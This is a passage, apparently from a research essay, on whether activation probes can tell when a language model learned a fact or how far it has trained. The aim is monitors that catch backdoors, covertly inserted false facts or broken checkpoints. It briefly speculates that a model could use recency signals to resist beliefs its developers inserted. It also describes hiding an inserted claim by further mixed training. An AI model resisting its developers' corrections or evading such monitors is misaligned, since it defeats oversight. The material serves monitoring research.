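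Schulz and colleagues found something similar in data from 46,381 people. A ridge regression with 1,400 parameters produced larger differences in prediction error between patients and healthy people than neural networks with 10 million and 46 million parameters, which predicted age more accurately. For depression, adding training data or training the networks for longer improved their age predictions but shrank the difference. Raising the ridge penalty above the best value for predicting age increased the difference, but usually only up to a point, and the penalty that increased it most varied between conditions.

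The pattern has exceptions. *A systematic review of multimodal brain age studies* covered ten studies and found no overall relationship between a clock's accuracy and its usefulness. In Mendy and Mersha's preprint, five clocks predicted mortality, and they included neither the clock most closely correlated with true age nor the one least correlated with it. Neither high nor low accuracy seems to be a good guide to usefulness, so a developer has to measure separately how well the prediction error detects problems.

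### Random changes are enough to build a clock

A clock can also be accurate without measuring any organised process of ageing. *Aging clocks based on accumulating stochastic variation* (Meyer and Schumacher, 2024) showed that random changes accumulating in simulated data are enough to build an accurate clock.

Suppose each of 514 DNA sites has a 1% chance per year of changing permanently. By age 50, about 203 sites will have changed, give or take 11, and about three more will change in the next year. Counting the changed sites therefore gives a person's age to within about 3.6 years, even though nobody could predict which sites would change. With ten times as many sites, the error would be about 1.1 years.

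The number 514 comes from a real clock that Zhang, Vallerga and colleagues (2019) described in *Improved precision of epigenetic clock estimates across tissues*. *Quantifying the stochastic component of epigenetic aging* describes a version built from random changes at the same sites. In immune cells, this version achieved an average R² of 0.78, compared with 0.86 for the original. On average, random change could account for about 90% of the R² of Zhang's clock, but only 75% for the less accurate Horvath clock. This fits a finding that Schulz and colleagues attribute to Zhang and colleagues, that a clock's association with mortality weakens as its age predictions improve.

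Defenders reply that random changes can still carry information about health. Meyer and Schumacher themselves found that predictions from such clocks differed significantly with smoking and calorie restriction. In the example above, if smoking raised the yearly chance of a change from 1% to 1.1%, a 50-year-old smoker would look 55. *Epigenetic Clocks*, a review, also argues that differences in biological age are less random than the changes that track the calendar. The residual can therefore still be useful, but the objection does mean that an accurate prediction is no evidence that the clock measures anything related to health.

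### What carries over to neural networks

Training is only analogous to aging, but it also involves randomness, for example in the order of the data. If the effects of this randomness accumulate in the activations, a probe could predict a model's age accurately while detecting little about what the model has learned.

Several problems that limit medical studies are easier to solve in networks. Saved checkpoints replace repeat scans, and repeated measurements of the same checkpoint barely vary, because the same weights and texts give essentially the same activations.

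Developers can also create their own test cases. To compare patients with healthy people, Schulz and colleagues had to match them on age, sex, education, income and several other factors. A developer can instead copy a checkpoint and plant a fault in the copy, so any difference between the copy's residual and the original's comes from the fault. But planted faults may not resemble the ones that arise by accident or through an attack.

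Medicine has other advantages. The brain-age studies had thousands of independent people, while PolyPythias has ten training runs at each size. Copying a checkpoint doesn't add an independent case, and retraining a large model is expensive. Brains also share an anatomy, so researchers can compare the same region across people, but the neurons of separately trained networks may not correspond.

Even with these advantages, brain clocks can transfer poorly to new groups of people. *Benchmarking the generalizability of brain age models* tested two clocks whose predictions had correlated with true age at 0.94 and 0.98 in their original evaluations. In new groups of young people, the correlations were between 0.29 and 0.84. Some of that drop is expected because the new groups covered a narrower range of ages, but the clocks also had to be retrained before their prediction errors matched those in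 earlier studies of young people.

There is a biological reason for brain-age gaps to detect disease. Brains lose tissue with age, and Alzheimer's disease also destroys tissue, so it makes a brain look older. In the study by Schulz and colleagues, the clocks that were best at detecting disease relied heavily on broad measures such as total grey matter volume. There is no comparable reason to expect a hidden backdoor to make a network look more or less trained.

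## Do activations record when something was learned?

A recently inserted fact is a more natural target for an age monitor than a backdoor, because the fact's age is part of the anomaly. If someone fine-tunes a model on a false claim, the model has trained on that claim more recently than its official training records indicate. A monitor could detect this mismatch if activations reveal how recently the model learned the claim.

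Krasheninnikov and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that activations record when something was learned. Their probes distinguish material learned in the first stage of fine-tuning from material learned in the last. It's less clear that the probes measure time, because models usually also predict recent material better than old material, and the probes could be detecting that difference instead.

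### Six sets of renamed people

The researchers took a database of famous people and replaced each name with an alias, so that the model could not identify anyone from what it had learned in pretraining. The aliases are random strings of letters in one version of the data and phrases such as "prickly cyan mouse" in the other. Each person has short questions and answers about when they were born, what they did and so on, and the researchers used four per person for training.

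They split 16,000 people into six sets of about 2,600 and fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on one set after another, with five passes through each. With a batch size of 128, this took about 400 updates per set and 2,500 in total, far fewer than the 143,000 steps of a Pythia run. They then asked the model a question it had never seen in training, such as what an alias means, and recorded its activations at every layer and token before it answered.

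To find a direction that represents recency, they averaged the activations over all the people in each set, at one layer and one token. Call these averages c₁ to c₆. The recency axis is

v = average of (c₁ − c₆)

taken over two fine-tuning runs and four test questions. The position of any activation z along the axis is v·z divided by the length of v.

In all four runs that the team plotted, the six averages fell along this axis in the order of training. The team computed the axis from two of those runs, and the calculation itself puts their sets 1 and 6 at opposite ends. It doesn't force the middle four sets into order, and it didn't use the other two runs. An axis computed from sets 5 and 6 alone also put the earlier sets in the right order, but axes computed from sets 1 and 2, or 2 and 3, put a few neighbouring sets in the wrong order.

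The axis was also similar across runs that used different aliases and differently worded data. The researchers suspect that the axis already existed in the pretrained model from which every run started. If so, the similarity is little evidence that models trained from separate random starts would share an axis, and the researchers don't expect them to. A developer would probably have to fit a new item-age probe for each pretrained model.

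Averages over thousands of people can line up even if individual people are hard to assign to the right set. The plane that best separates the six averages captures only 1.13% of the variation among individual activations. To classify individual people, the team fitted a logistic regression probe for each pair of sets, using 80% of the people in the two sets, and tested it on the other 20%. The language model had trained on everyone, including the people held out from the probe.

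The probe that distinguished set 1 from set 6 was right over 90% of the time with random-string aliases and about 80% with the phrases. Neighbouring sets were harder to tell apart, especially old ones (sets 1 and 2 were harder than sets 5 and 6). The averages of the recent sets also lie further apart on the axis. A predictor of item age would therefore probably date recent items more precisely than old ones, and a one-stage error would be more surprising for a recent item.

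Three checks make it unlikely that the probes were exploiting an accident of the data. Accuracy fell to 50%, which is chance, when the researchers

- mixed all six sets together from the beginning of fine-tuning,
- took the activations from a model that they hadn't fine-tuned, or
- shuffled the labels used to fit the probe.

The result also doesn't depend on repeating the same examples. The probes did as well as in the original version with phrases when there were five times as many different examples per person and the model trained on each set only once. The team replicated the main finding in three Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. In Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights, the probes distinguished the first set from the last about 85% of the time.

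A model can also learn to use this information itself. The researchers fine-tuned a model on two sets in turn, then trained it to say which stage an alias came from. It answered correctly for 79.8% of the aliases held out of this extra training. The researchers speculate that a model could use such information to recognise and resist beliefs developers had recently inserted, but they didn't test whether any model does so without being trained to.

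### What moves a set along the axis

If the axis measures item age, a set's position should depend only on when the model last trained on it. The researchers tested this by training the model for a seventh stage on one of the six sets. That set moved to the recent end of the axis, so its position can't depend only on when the model first trained on it. But some of the other sets moved too. When the seventh stage repeated set 4, for example, sets 5 and 6 sometimes moved with it and swapped places.

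The amount of training also affects how recent a set looks. When one set got 15 passes instead of five, its average moved further towards the recent end. The six sets stayed in the right order, but the researchers expect that a large enough difference in training would reverse the order of neighbouring sets. An old fact that appeared very often in training could then look more recent than a new fact that appeared a few times.

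The order in which the model learned the sets still showed in its activations after the data were mixed. After the six stages, the researchers trained for another 30 passes on all six sets shuffled together, which made every set equally recent, and refitted the probes along the way. Accuracy for sets 1 and 6 fell from over 90% to about 63% with random strings, and from about 80% to about 60% with phrases. Most of the fall came in the first few passes, and accuracy then stayed nearly flat. Even at the end, the averages were closer together but still in their original order. Time since last exposure can't explain this. The researchers find the average time of all exposures a more plausible explanation, but they doubt it too, because the difference should have kept shrinking over the 30 passes.

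All these experiments test whether a probe can tell when the model learned about a person, not when it learned an individual statement about them. To test statements, the researchers ran a separate two-stage experiment in which every person appeared in both stages but with different questions in each. The probe had to identify the stage in which the model had trained on a given question about a given person. Its accuracy was only about 60%, and the signal disappeared after mixed training.

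This experiment most closely resembles a realistic case of inserting a fact. Someone who plants a false claim about a well-known company adds one statement about a subject that already appears many times in the training data. The 90% figure, however, applies to subjects that first appeared in training at a known stage.

### Is the probe reading the loss?

A language model's *loss* on a token is low if the model gave that token a high probability before seeing it. Models tend to have lower loss on text they trained on recently, so a simpler explanation of the recency axis is that it reflects loss. Drori raised this possibility in a short post, *LLMs linearly represent the accuracy of their next-token predictions*.

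A language model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a *logit*, and then converts these scores into probabilities. Drori used least squares to predict the logit that Llama-3.2-1B had given a token from the model's activations just after it read that token. The predictions had an R² above 0.6 in the second half of the network, except in the last layer. The activations therefore contain a fairly good linear record of how well the model predicted the token it has just read. If the tokens of recently learned aliases are easier for the model to predict, a probe could separate new aliases from old ones even if the activations don't record when each alias was learned.

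The premise about recent data also holds in full pretraining. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, found that Pythia and OLMo models tend to give higher probability to training examples they saw later in training. The effect is weak for any one example but clear over many. When the team tested one Pythia model against the training order of another, which had seen its data in a different order, the correlation between probability and position in that order was close to zero.

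Krasheninnikov and colleagues looked for simple explanations of this kind by matching early and late aliases on measurable properties. Six properties describe the activations themselves, such as their overall length and largest value, and seven describe the logits, such as the highest logit and the entropy, a measure of the model's uncertainty. For each group of properties, the researchers sorted the examples into bins and discarded examples until each bin held as many early examples as late ones. They then fitted a new probe to the remaining examples and compared it with a probe fitted to a random sample of the same size.

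The matched probes did about as well as those fitted on random samples at all but two or three of the last ten token positions. At one position, the activations of early and late aliases had the same average length, but a probe reached about 70% accuracy.

These results alone don't rule out Drori's explanation, because none of the 13 properties depends on which token was correct. A model can be very sure of a wrong token, and the entropy and highest logit would look the same as if it were right. However, the team also matched aliases on the probabilities the model had given to earlier tokens in the question and on several measures of its earlier uncertainty. These quantities are much closer to the one Drori predicted, and matching on them had almost no effect at most positions. Matching on the model's confidence and the variety of its output over 20 sampled continuations lowered accuracy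 by several percentage points at most positions.

The matching leaves some room for the loss explanation. Examples in the same bin can still differ slightly, and a probe can add up many small differences. The test questions also contain no answers, so none of the listed properties measures the model's loss on the facts it learned about each person. The two explanations fit the other experiments about equally well:

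| Finding | If the axis tracks time since last training | If the axis tracks loss |
|---|---|---|
| Aliases the model has never seen lie at the old end | Compatible | Expected |
| Retraining on a set moves it to the recent end | Expected | Expected |
| Fifteen passes instead of five move a set further | Unexpected | Expected |
| The order survives 30 passes of mixed training | Unexpected | Possible, if small differences in loss survive too |
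| Matching on the probabilities of earlier tokens changes little | Expected | Unexpected |

One way to decide between them is to delete the loss information from the activations and see whether a new probe can still tell early from late. If u is the direction that best predicts the loss, scaled to length 1, the activations without it are

z′ = z − (u·z)u

If the accuracy of a probe fitted to z′ fell to about 50%, the loss would be enough to explain the probe's original accuracy. If it stayed near 90%, the activations would have to contain other information about training order. Information about the loss may be spread over several directions, so the researchers would need to repeat the deletion until they could no longer predict the loss from the activations.

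In *The Geometry of Forgetting*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test on a related question. They fitted probes to detect whether a fact, such as who coaches a football team, had changed since the model's training ended. On six models, the probes had AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.95. When they deleted the directions that best predicted whether the model's answer was correct and how uncertain it was, the AUROC of a refitted probe changed by no more than 0.001. This shows that the test is practical, but it doesn't settle anything about item age, since a model may learn a fact in the last step of training and the fact may change the next day.

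Another way is to train a model so that the most recent data doesn't have the lowest loss. Krasheninnikov and colleagues used a constant learning rate, so more recent data probably had lower loss. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (Bergsma, Dey and Hestness, 2026) plots the final model's loss on each training batch against when the model saw that batch. In one setup, the learning rate dropped to a hundredth of its peak after 70% of training, and the final model's loss was lowest on data from before the drop and higher on the data it saw last.

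The six-stage experiment could use this design by lowering the learning rate before the sixth set. The axis would track time if set 6 still ended up at the recent end, and loss if set 5 took its place. The rate would have to drop by less than a hundredfold, or the model might barely learn the sixth set.

Whether a probe relies on loss matters for a monitor because the relationship between loss and item age depends on the training recipe. Bergsma and colleagues found that the shape of their curve depends mainly on the learning-rate schedule and on a timescale of 1/(ηλ) steps, where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay, a setting that steadily shrinks the weights. A longer timescale moves the lowest point of the curve earlier. A probe that relies on loss and is fitted under one recipe will therefore misdate items in a model trained under another. If the loss falls and then rises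 towards the end of training, items of two different ages can have the same loss, and no predictor that uses loss alone could tell them apart.

### Frequency leaves a trace too

In the six-stage experiment, the model trained on every set for the same number of passes. Real training data is much less even, and the number of times a fact appears also affects a model's activations. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, estimated this number from the network's internals. Given the words "Miles Davis plays the", a model should produce "trumpet". For some relations, a single linear formula, Ws + b, can turn the activations s for different musicians into good approximations of the activations from which the model produces their instruments.

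The researchers scored each formula partly by whether it gave the same answer as the model. They also tested whether they could use it to edit the activations for Miles Davis so that the model would say "guitar". Across 25 kinds of fact, the success rate of these edits correlated at 0.82 with how often the two terms appeared together in the training data. In the two larger models, edits worked almost every time once the pairs in a relation had appeared together about one or two thousand times on average. In a model with 1 billion parameters, this took over 4,000 appearances on average. It made no difference whether a model reached its threshold early or late in pretraining.

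The team then fitted a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict how often a term had appeared in the training data of OLMo-7B. For kinds of fact it hadn't been fitted on, about 70% of its predictions for the answer term, such as "trumpet", were within a factor of ten of the true frequency. Predicting how often two terms appeared together was harder, and the forest barely beat always guessing the average.

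The forest also worked to some extent on a model from a different developer with different training data. When fitted on OLMo and tested on GPT-J, it was within a factor of ten for 65% of terms, compared with 42% for a version that used only the model's output probabilities and accuracy, and 31% for always guessing the average. When fitted on GPT-J and tested on OLMo, it was within a factor of ten for 49% of terms, compared with 41% for both alternatives. This is better evidence of transfer between models than there is for the recency axis, because OLMo and GPT-J don't share a pretrained starting point. It may help that the forest uses scores that mean the same thing in any model, whereas a linear probe uses the activations directly.

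Individual predictions can be very inaccurate. Princess Diana appears 27,094 times in GPT-J's training data. The forest predicted 5,826 appearances from the activations for Prince William, but only 131 from those for Prince Harry, which is too low by a factor of 207. An anomaly detector based on the error in predicted frequency would have to tolerate errors this large on ordinary facts, so it could detect only very large discrepancies.

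A probe for item age could also misclassify a common fact as recent, because frequency affects activations regardless of when the exposures happen, and extra passes move material towards the recent end of Krasheninnikov and colleagues' axis.

### What an error in item age would flag

The recency probes are classifiers that choose between two known stages, and the frequency forest is a regression. Their developers measured their accuracy on ordinary items, and nobody used their errors to detect anomalous items. The recency probes don't output an age in steps, so a developer would first have to replace them with a regression fitted to many known item ages.

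Suppose a developer had such a regression. The training log shows that the model last trained on the maximum safe dose of a certain drug 90,000 steps ago, but the regression predicts 2,000 steps. The residual is −88,000 steps, so the fact looks far too recent. Somebody may have fine-tuned the model on a false dose without recording it, which is the case that the monitor is meant to catch. But there are several innocent explanations:

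- The model trained on the same fact more recently in different words, and the developer's search of the data missed it.
- The fact appeared unusually often, and the repetition made it look recent.
- The model recently trained on related facts about the same drug, which moved this one along with them, as happened to some sets when the researchers retrained on another.
- The prediction was simply wrong, as it will be for some ordinary facts.

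A positive residual would mean that a fact looks older than it should. The model may have trained on it recently without learning it well, perhaps because the learning rate was very low by then.

The developer can reduce the problem of repetition by comparing like with like. Let a be the recorded age of a fact, n the number of times it appears in the data, and â its predicted age. Instead of â − a, the monitor can use

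r = â − m(a, n)

where m(a, n) is the average prediction for ordinary facts with the same recorded age and a similar count. A frequent fact would then raise an alarm only if it looked recent *for a frequent fact*. This needs a count for every fact that the monitor checks, and the count is only as good as the search behind it. If the search finds a single phrasing that appears 50 times and misses the other 5,000 appearances, the fact will still look suspicious.

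Errors on ordinary facts are a bigger obstacle, because a developer would probably check many facts to find a few bad ones. Suppose a model holds 10,000 old facts and ten recently inserted ones. A probe that is right 90% of the time on both kinds would catch nine of the ten but would also flag 1,000 old facts. If the developer raised the threshold so that the probe flagged only 1% of old facts, it would still raise 100 false alarms and would catch about six of the ten, assuming the scores of both kinds are normally distributed with the same spread. At the 60% accuracy that the researchers found for individual statements, a probe that flagged 1% of old facts would catch about 3% of inserted facts, so it would most likely miss all ten.

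Checking facts in groups would work better than checking them one at a time. If someone inserted 25 related claims and the errors on them were independent, averaging their scores would raise an accuracy of 60% to about 90%. The real gain would probably be smaller, because the claims would share a subject and a source, making their errors correlated. Even so, this kind of monitor seems better suited to detecting unrecorded training on a topic than to checking a single sentence.

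Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, provide some evidence on facts that researchers inserted deliberately. They fine-tuned models on many synthetic documents, such as invented news articles and textbooks, that presented a false claim as true. In one experiment, they inserted 20 false and 20 true facts into Llama 3.1 8B and fitted linear probes to tell true statements from false ones, testing each probe on a subject it hadn't been fitted on. They included the true facts partly so that the probes couldn't succeed by detecting recent training, and cited Krasheninnikov and colleagues' result as the reason.

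The probes detected most of the inserted falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones, including every false claim about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about slightly earlier events. When Slocum and colleagues removed the inserted true facts, recent training became a usable clue to falsehood. The probes then caught more of the false claims about the earlier events but still missed all of those about the later ones. This result is only mildly discouraging for a monitor based on item age, because the probes also had to separate true from false among facts that nobody had inserted, where recency is no help. A probe fitted to detect recency alone might have caught more.

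An attacker could also try to hide an inserted false claim by continuing to train the model on a mixture of old and new material. In Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiments, further training on mixed data erased the trace of individual statements and lowered the accuracy for whole subjects to about 63%. An item-age probe might therefore detect little, even if the model retained the claim.

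## Do activations record how far a model has been trained?

Estimating how far a whole model has been trained should be easier than estimating when it learned a single fact, because training changes every layer and a developer can average the activations over thousands of texts to reduce noise. However, the published evidence on whole models is less direct than the evidence on single facts. The closest studies either use weights or outputs instead of activations, or use activations to predict something other than training stage.

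### The public checkpoints

The original Pythia suite has ten models with between 14 million and 12 billion parameters, and one training run for each. The extra runs by van der Wal and colleagues cover the five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. These runs use the same text, code and settings as the originals, but they start from different weights and group the text into different batches. The differences between runs of the same size therefore show how much chance alone affects a model at a given point in training. No such estimate exists for the larger Pythia models.

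The runs can't show how a change of training recipe would affect the prediction, because they all use the same learning-rate schedule. After a short warm-up, the rate falls along a cosine curve until the end of training, so each rate corresponds to one point in training. A probe that only detected the learning rate would therefore pass almost any test on these checkpoints.

### A probe fitted on one run may fail on the next

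Suppose a layer has two activations, z₁ and z₂, and a probe fitted on run A predicts that a checkpoint has trained for 20,000 × z₁ steps. A healthy checkpoint of run A at step 60,000 has activations (3, 1), so the probe is right. Run B has learned the same thing with its two neurons in the opposite order, so its activations at step 60,000 are (1, 3). The probe predicts 20,000 steps, which is 40,000 too few, although nothing is wrong with the model.

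Besides ordering their neurons differently, real runs can represent the same content along different combinations of neurons. Some of the change during training may also be random drift. In a large layer, the drifts of two separate runs would be nearly perpendicular, so a probe fitted to run A's drift would barely detect run B's. The probe could still predict the training stage of other checkpoints from run A very accurately, so a convincing test needs separate runs.

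One remedy is to use features that don't depend on the order of the neurons. The simplest is the length of the activation vector, which is √10 for both (3, 1) and (1, 3). Another is the spectrum of the covariance matrix, which is the set of eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂ and so on of the covariance of a checkpoint's activations across many texts. Each eigenvalue is the variance along one of a set of perpendicular directions. Reordering or rotating the activations doesn't change the eigenvalues. The *participation ratio*, (Σλ)²/Σλ², turns them into a rough count of the directions in which the activations vary. For example, eigenvalues of 8, 1 and 1 give about 1.5 directions, while 4, 3 and 3 give about 2.9.

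These features don't record which directions a layer uses, so they miss any fault that changes only the directions. They also depend on scale, which is partly arbitrary. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied Pythia's output matrix, which converts the last layer's activations into a logit for each token. They point out that multiplying an activation by a constant just before this matrix, and dividing the corresponding weights by the same constant, leaves every logit unchanged. Two models with identical outputs can therefore have different activation lengths and spectra.

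The other remedy is to align each run with a reference model. Let Z hold one model's activations on a set of texts, with one row per text, and let R hold the reference model's activations on the same texts. *Orthogonal Procrustes* alignment finds the rotation Q (possibly with a reflection) that minimizes |ZQ − R|. The solution is Q = UVᵀ, where UΣVᵀ is the singular value decomposition of ZᵀR. The developer fits a probe on the reference run and applies it to ZQ instead of Z.

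Alignment can remove real differences along with arbitrary ones. He et al. took Pythia-1B's activations at step 1,000 and tested whether the model preferred the right verb form, such as "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". It was right 80.0% of the time with the output matrix from that step and 92.5% of the time with the matrix from the end of training. Accuracy fell to 56.6% (chance is 50%) when they used the final matrix after rotating it to match the step-1,000 matrix as closely as possible.

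A similar problem could affect an age probe, although that experiment rotated output matrices within one run rather than activations between runs. If training mainly rotates the activations, a rotation that makes an old checkpoint resemble a young reference model also makes the probe underestimate the checkpoint's age. A developer could reduce this risk by computing the rotation once per run, from an early checkpoint, and using it for all later checkpoints.

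### What changes, and how steadily

A model's training stage can be predicted from its activations only if something in them keeps changing at a similar pace in every run. Van der Wal and colleagues fitted probes to Pythia's activations for seven language tasks, such as identifying parts of speech and the topic of a text. Except in the smallest models, most scores rose from about step 1,000 and levelled off around step 10,000, 7% of the way through training. These scores could help date an early checkpoint, but they couldn't distinguish a model at step 50,000 from one at step 140,000.

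The activations did continue to change. The team also measured the angle between the probes for consecutive checkpoints, where 0° means the same directions carry the information and 90° means entirely different directions do. The angle rose until about step 1,000, stayed level until about step 10,000, and then fell to around 20° by the end. A probe for age could use this continuing change, but the angles don't show whether different runs move in the same directions. The angle itself might also indicate a model's age, although it may only reflect the falling learning rate.

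Test scores are a worse guide to age. At every size except 410 million parameters, accuracy dropped at some point between steps 10,000 and 100,000, so a model can have the same score at two different ages. Separate runs also gave different answers to individual questions. From about step 10,000 onwards, their agreement had a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

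Early in training, a model's activations can also indicate a later stage of training than its outputs do. At step 512 of Pythia-6.9B, a probe that He and colleagues fitted to the activations correctly identified whether the subject of a simple sentence was singular or plural 93% of the time. The model chose the right verb form only 50% of the time, no better than chance. By step 2,000, both the probe and the model were right every time. In three Pythia models, the output matrix changed most during this period, between steps 512 and about 1,600.

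The pace of that development depends on the training recipe. The team trained three models with 31 million parameters that differed only in the learning rate of the output matrix. Each fourfold increase in this rate halved the step at which the matrix's components typically peaked in size, from 128 to 64 to 32. The final losses differed by no more than 0.06 nats (units of loss based on natural logarithms), so an age estimate based on the output matrix would differ between models that end up about equally good. The team trained only one model per setting, but its released checkpoints could be used for a first check of how an age probe responds to harmless changes in the recipe.

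Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning*, tracked a quantity called the *local learning coefficient*. It measures how much the loss rises when the weights move slightly away from their current values:

λ̂ = nβ × (average loss at nearby weights − loss at the current weights)

where n is the number of training examples and β = 1/log n. A higher coefficient indicates a more complex model. The calculation uses weights and the loss on training data, but not activations.

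The team trained a two-layer language model for 50,000 steps and divided its training into five stages, which ended at steps 900, 6,500, 8,500, 17,000 and 50,000. The coefficient changed by +26.4, +22.5, −1.57, +8.62 and +1.77 in these stages. Because it fell in the third stage, it took some values at three points in training. The last stage took up two-thirds of training but contributed only 3% of the total rise, so a small error in measuring the coefficient there would correspond to thousands of steps. The researchers trained the model only once, so they couldn't test whether another run would reach the same stages at the same steps.

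### Training maps and the two bad runs

Combining several measurements can track training progress better than any one of them. *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) combines 14 statistics of the weights, including their norms, averages and variances, using a *hidden Markov model*. This kind of model represents training as movement through a few unobserved states, each with its own typical measurements and its own probabilities of moving to other states. The resulting diagram of states and transitions is called a *training map*.

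Some training setups produce more consistent paths across runs than others. All 40 runs of one image classifier passed through the same states in the same order, and the norms of their weights rose at every transition. The classifier's runs began to vary when the researchers removed two components that stabilise training. Networks learning modular addition also took several different paths, and some learned the task thousands of epochs before others.

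Hu and colleagues call a state a *detour* if some runs skip it and runs that spend longer in it take longer to learn the task. Runs that take a detour can still learn the task, so an age monitor might raise false alarms on them.

Van der Wal and colleagues applied the same method to PolyPythias. The table shows the average step at which the runs changed state, with the spread between runs:

| Model size | State 0 to 1 | State 1 to 2 | State 2 to 3 | State 3 to 4 |
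|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 5,000 ± 700 | 38,000 ± 3,500 | 72,000 ± 2,200 | 108,000 ± 2,700 |
| 31 million | 7,000 ± 700 | 42,000 ± 2,600 | 69,000 ± 2,100 | 104,000 ± 2,000 |
| 70 million | 6,000 ± 600 | 28,000 ± 3,100 | 58,000 ± 3,300 | 94,000 ± 2,500 |
| 160 million | 2,000 ± 0 | 18,000 ± 800 | 61,000 ± 1,500 | 100,000 ± 1,600 |
| 410 million, without the two bad runs | 18,000 ± 22,600 | 35,000 ± 24,100 | 73,000 ± 20,900 | 114,000 ± 4,900 |

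At 160 million parameters, these states roughly indicate how long a model has been trained. If a developer dated each checkpoint to the middle of its state's usual span, the typical error would be about 11,000 steps and R² would be about 0.92. But at 410 million parameters, the timing of each of the first three transitions had a spread of more than 20,000 steps across the eight apparently normal runs. This is the only size with known bad runs, so it provides the best public test of an age alarm, but it is also the size at which healthy runs differ most.

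The two bad runs moved straight from state 2 to state 4, which normally begins around step 114,000, and later fell back to state 0, which normally ends around step 18,000. A predictor based on the states would therefore overestimate their age at first and greatly underestimate it later. An alarm that responded only to low predicted ages would miss the first deviation.

The researchers also used the time spent in each state to predict a run's final accuracy. At 410 million parameters, the regression had an R² of 0.99. This is less impressive given that there were only ten runs and four free predictors, which would give an average R² of about 0.44 even on random data. The two bad runs also account for much of the variation in accuracy.

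Stronger evidence comes from state models fitted only on runs with 31, 70 or 160 million parameters, which gave an R² of at least 0.96 for the 410-million-parameter runs. These state models were not fitted on the bad runs, although the final regression was. This partly answers the objection that the original state model was fitted on the bad runs it was supposed to detect. However, the state model fitted on the smallest size gave an R² of only 0.18.

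None of this has yet produced an early forecast of final accuracy; a reliable one needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps. A training map may still help flag an unusual run, even if it can't show early on how badly the run will end.

Schürholt and colleagues' predictor of training epoch also uses weights, and evidence from weights may not apply to activations. For a fixed set of texts, the weights determine the activations, so the activations contain no information about training stage beyond what is in the weights, and they can contain less. For example, doubling all the weights and biases that feed into a normalisation layer has almost no effect on the layer's output, because the layer rescales its input. If a predictor relies on the growth of such weights, a probe on the later activations may fail.

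### Predicting performance instead of age

*Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (Liu, Lun and colleagues, 2026) uses activations to predict how well a checkpoint performs. Its best probe is a small transformer that takes in the activations from every layer of OLMo3-7B as the model processes a question, and predicts how often the model will answer correctly. The researchers measured the true rate by sampling eight answers to each question.

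On a checkpoint from step 800,000, the probe had an average AUROC of 0.79 across six tests, while linear probes and a predictor based on loss both had 0.58. The AUROC measures how well each method separates questions the model usually gets right from those it usually gets wrong. A probe could therefore do well by recognising hard questions, without detecting much about the model's condition.

The researchers tested this by adding random noise to the checkpoint's weights:

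| Checkpoint | True average score | Predicted average score | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.498 | 0.516 | +0.018 |
| With weak noise | 0.459 | 0.504 | +0.045 |
| With strong noise | 0.292 | 0.456 | +0.163 |

The strong noise lowered the true score by 0.21 but the predicted score by only 0.06. The AUROC of the probe fitted on the original checkpoint fell only slightly, from 0.79 to 0.76. So the probe could still rank the questions, but its predictions missed most of the drop in the true score.

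Liu and colleagues suggest using a drop in the *predicted* score as a warning that takes little compute. The prediction error gives a clearer signal, since it was nine times as large with strong noise as without. But calculating that error requires the true score, which already reveals the damage. Predicting age avoids this problem because the training log contains the true value.

The study also gives some evidence that activations keep their meaning over much of a run. A probe fitted at step 200,000 had an AUROC of 0.76 on that checkpoint and 0.75 on the final one, more than a million steps later. Results were similar for another model, Apertus-8B, but the researchers fitted new probes to it, so they didn't test transfer between runs. Whatever these probes rely on changes so little that it would probably be a poor predictor of training stage.

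### The broken checkpoint at step 116,000

An activation monitor would miss a fault in the output matrix, such as the one He and colleagues found in Pythia-1B's public checkpoint at step 116,000. They combined activations from other checkpoints with output matrices from different steps and measured the loss on Wikipedia text in nine languages. With activations from step 47,000, the loss was 2.50 nats using the matrix from step 102,000, 5.55 using the faulty one from step 116,000, and 2.95 using the one from step 130,000. Replacing the step-102,000 matrix with the faulty one therefore lowered the typical probability of the correct token from about 8% to 0.4%. With activations from step 143,000, the losses with the same three matrices were 1.93, 4.06 and 1.78.

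An age probe on the hidden layers wouldn't detect a fault confined to the output matrix. The model computes its hidden activations before it uses this matrix, and Pythia uses a separate matrix to convert input tokens into activations. Damage to the output matrix alone therefore leaves every hidden activation unchanged, so d = 0 in the earlier notation and the residual stays the same. The monitor would give a normal reading even if the model's predictions were badly damaged. In a model that uses the same matrix for input and output, the fault would change the activations from the first layer onwards, and the probe might detect it.

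The fault in Pythia-1B may not be confined to the output matrix. The experiment didn't include hidden activations from step 116,000, so it doesn't show whether the other layers were affected. They should be normal if the matrix was damaged only when the checkpoint was saved. But if it was damaged during training, later updates to the other layers would have depended on the faulty matrix, so the activations could have changed too.

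The fault seems to have been brief. Interpolating between the output matrices at steps 102,000 and 116,000 gives a poor approximation of the one at step 113,000, which suggests that the matrix at step 102,000 didn't have the same fault.

A developer could settle the question with the public checkpoints by combining the hidden activations from step 116,000 with the output matrix from step 115,000 or 117,000. They would first need to check that this matrix works normally with activations from its own checkpoint. If the loss returned to normal, the hidden layers would be largely healthy. The developer could also fit an age probe on the run's other checkpoints and check whether its error at step 116,000 was unusual. Because there is only one run at this size, the result would apply only to this model.

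The methods in this section would respond differently to a fault confined to the output matrix:

| Method | What it reads | Would it register the fault? |
|---|---|---|
| Age probe on hidden layers | Activations | No |
| Performance probe | Activations | Only if someone compares its prediction with the true score |
| Training map | Weight statistics | Only if the statistics cover the output matrix |
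| Local learning coefficient | Weights and loss | Probably |
| Loss or test scores | Outputs | Yes |

Hu and colleagues left embedding matrices out of their training maps, so a monitor that also excluded them might miss the fault even though it reads weights. The performance probe would miss the fault for the same reason as the age probe, but if it predicted a normal score and the model did much worse, the developer would have reason to look for the fault after the hidden layers.

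## Building the monitor and testing it fairly

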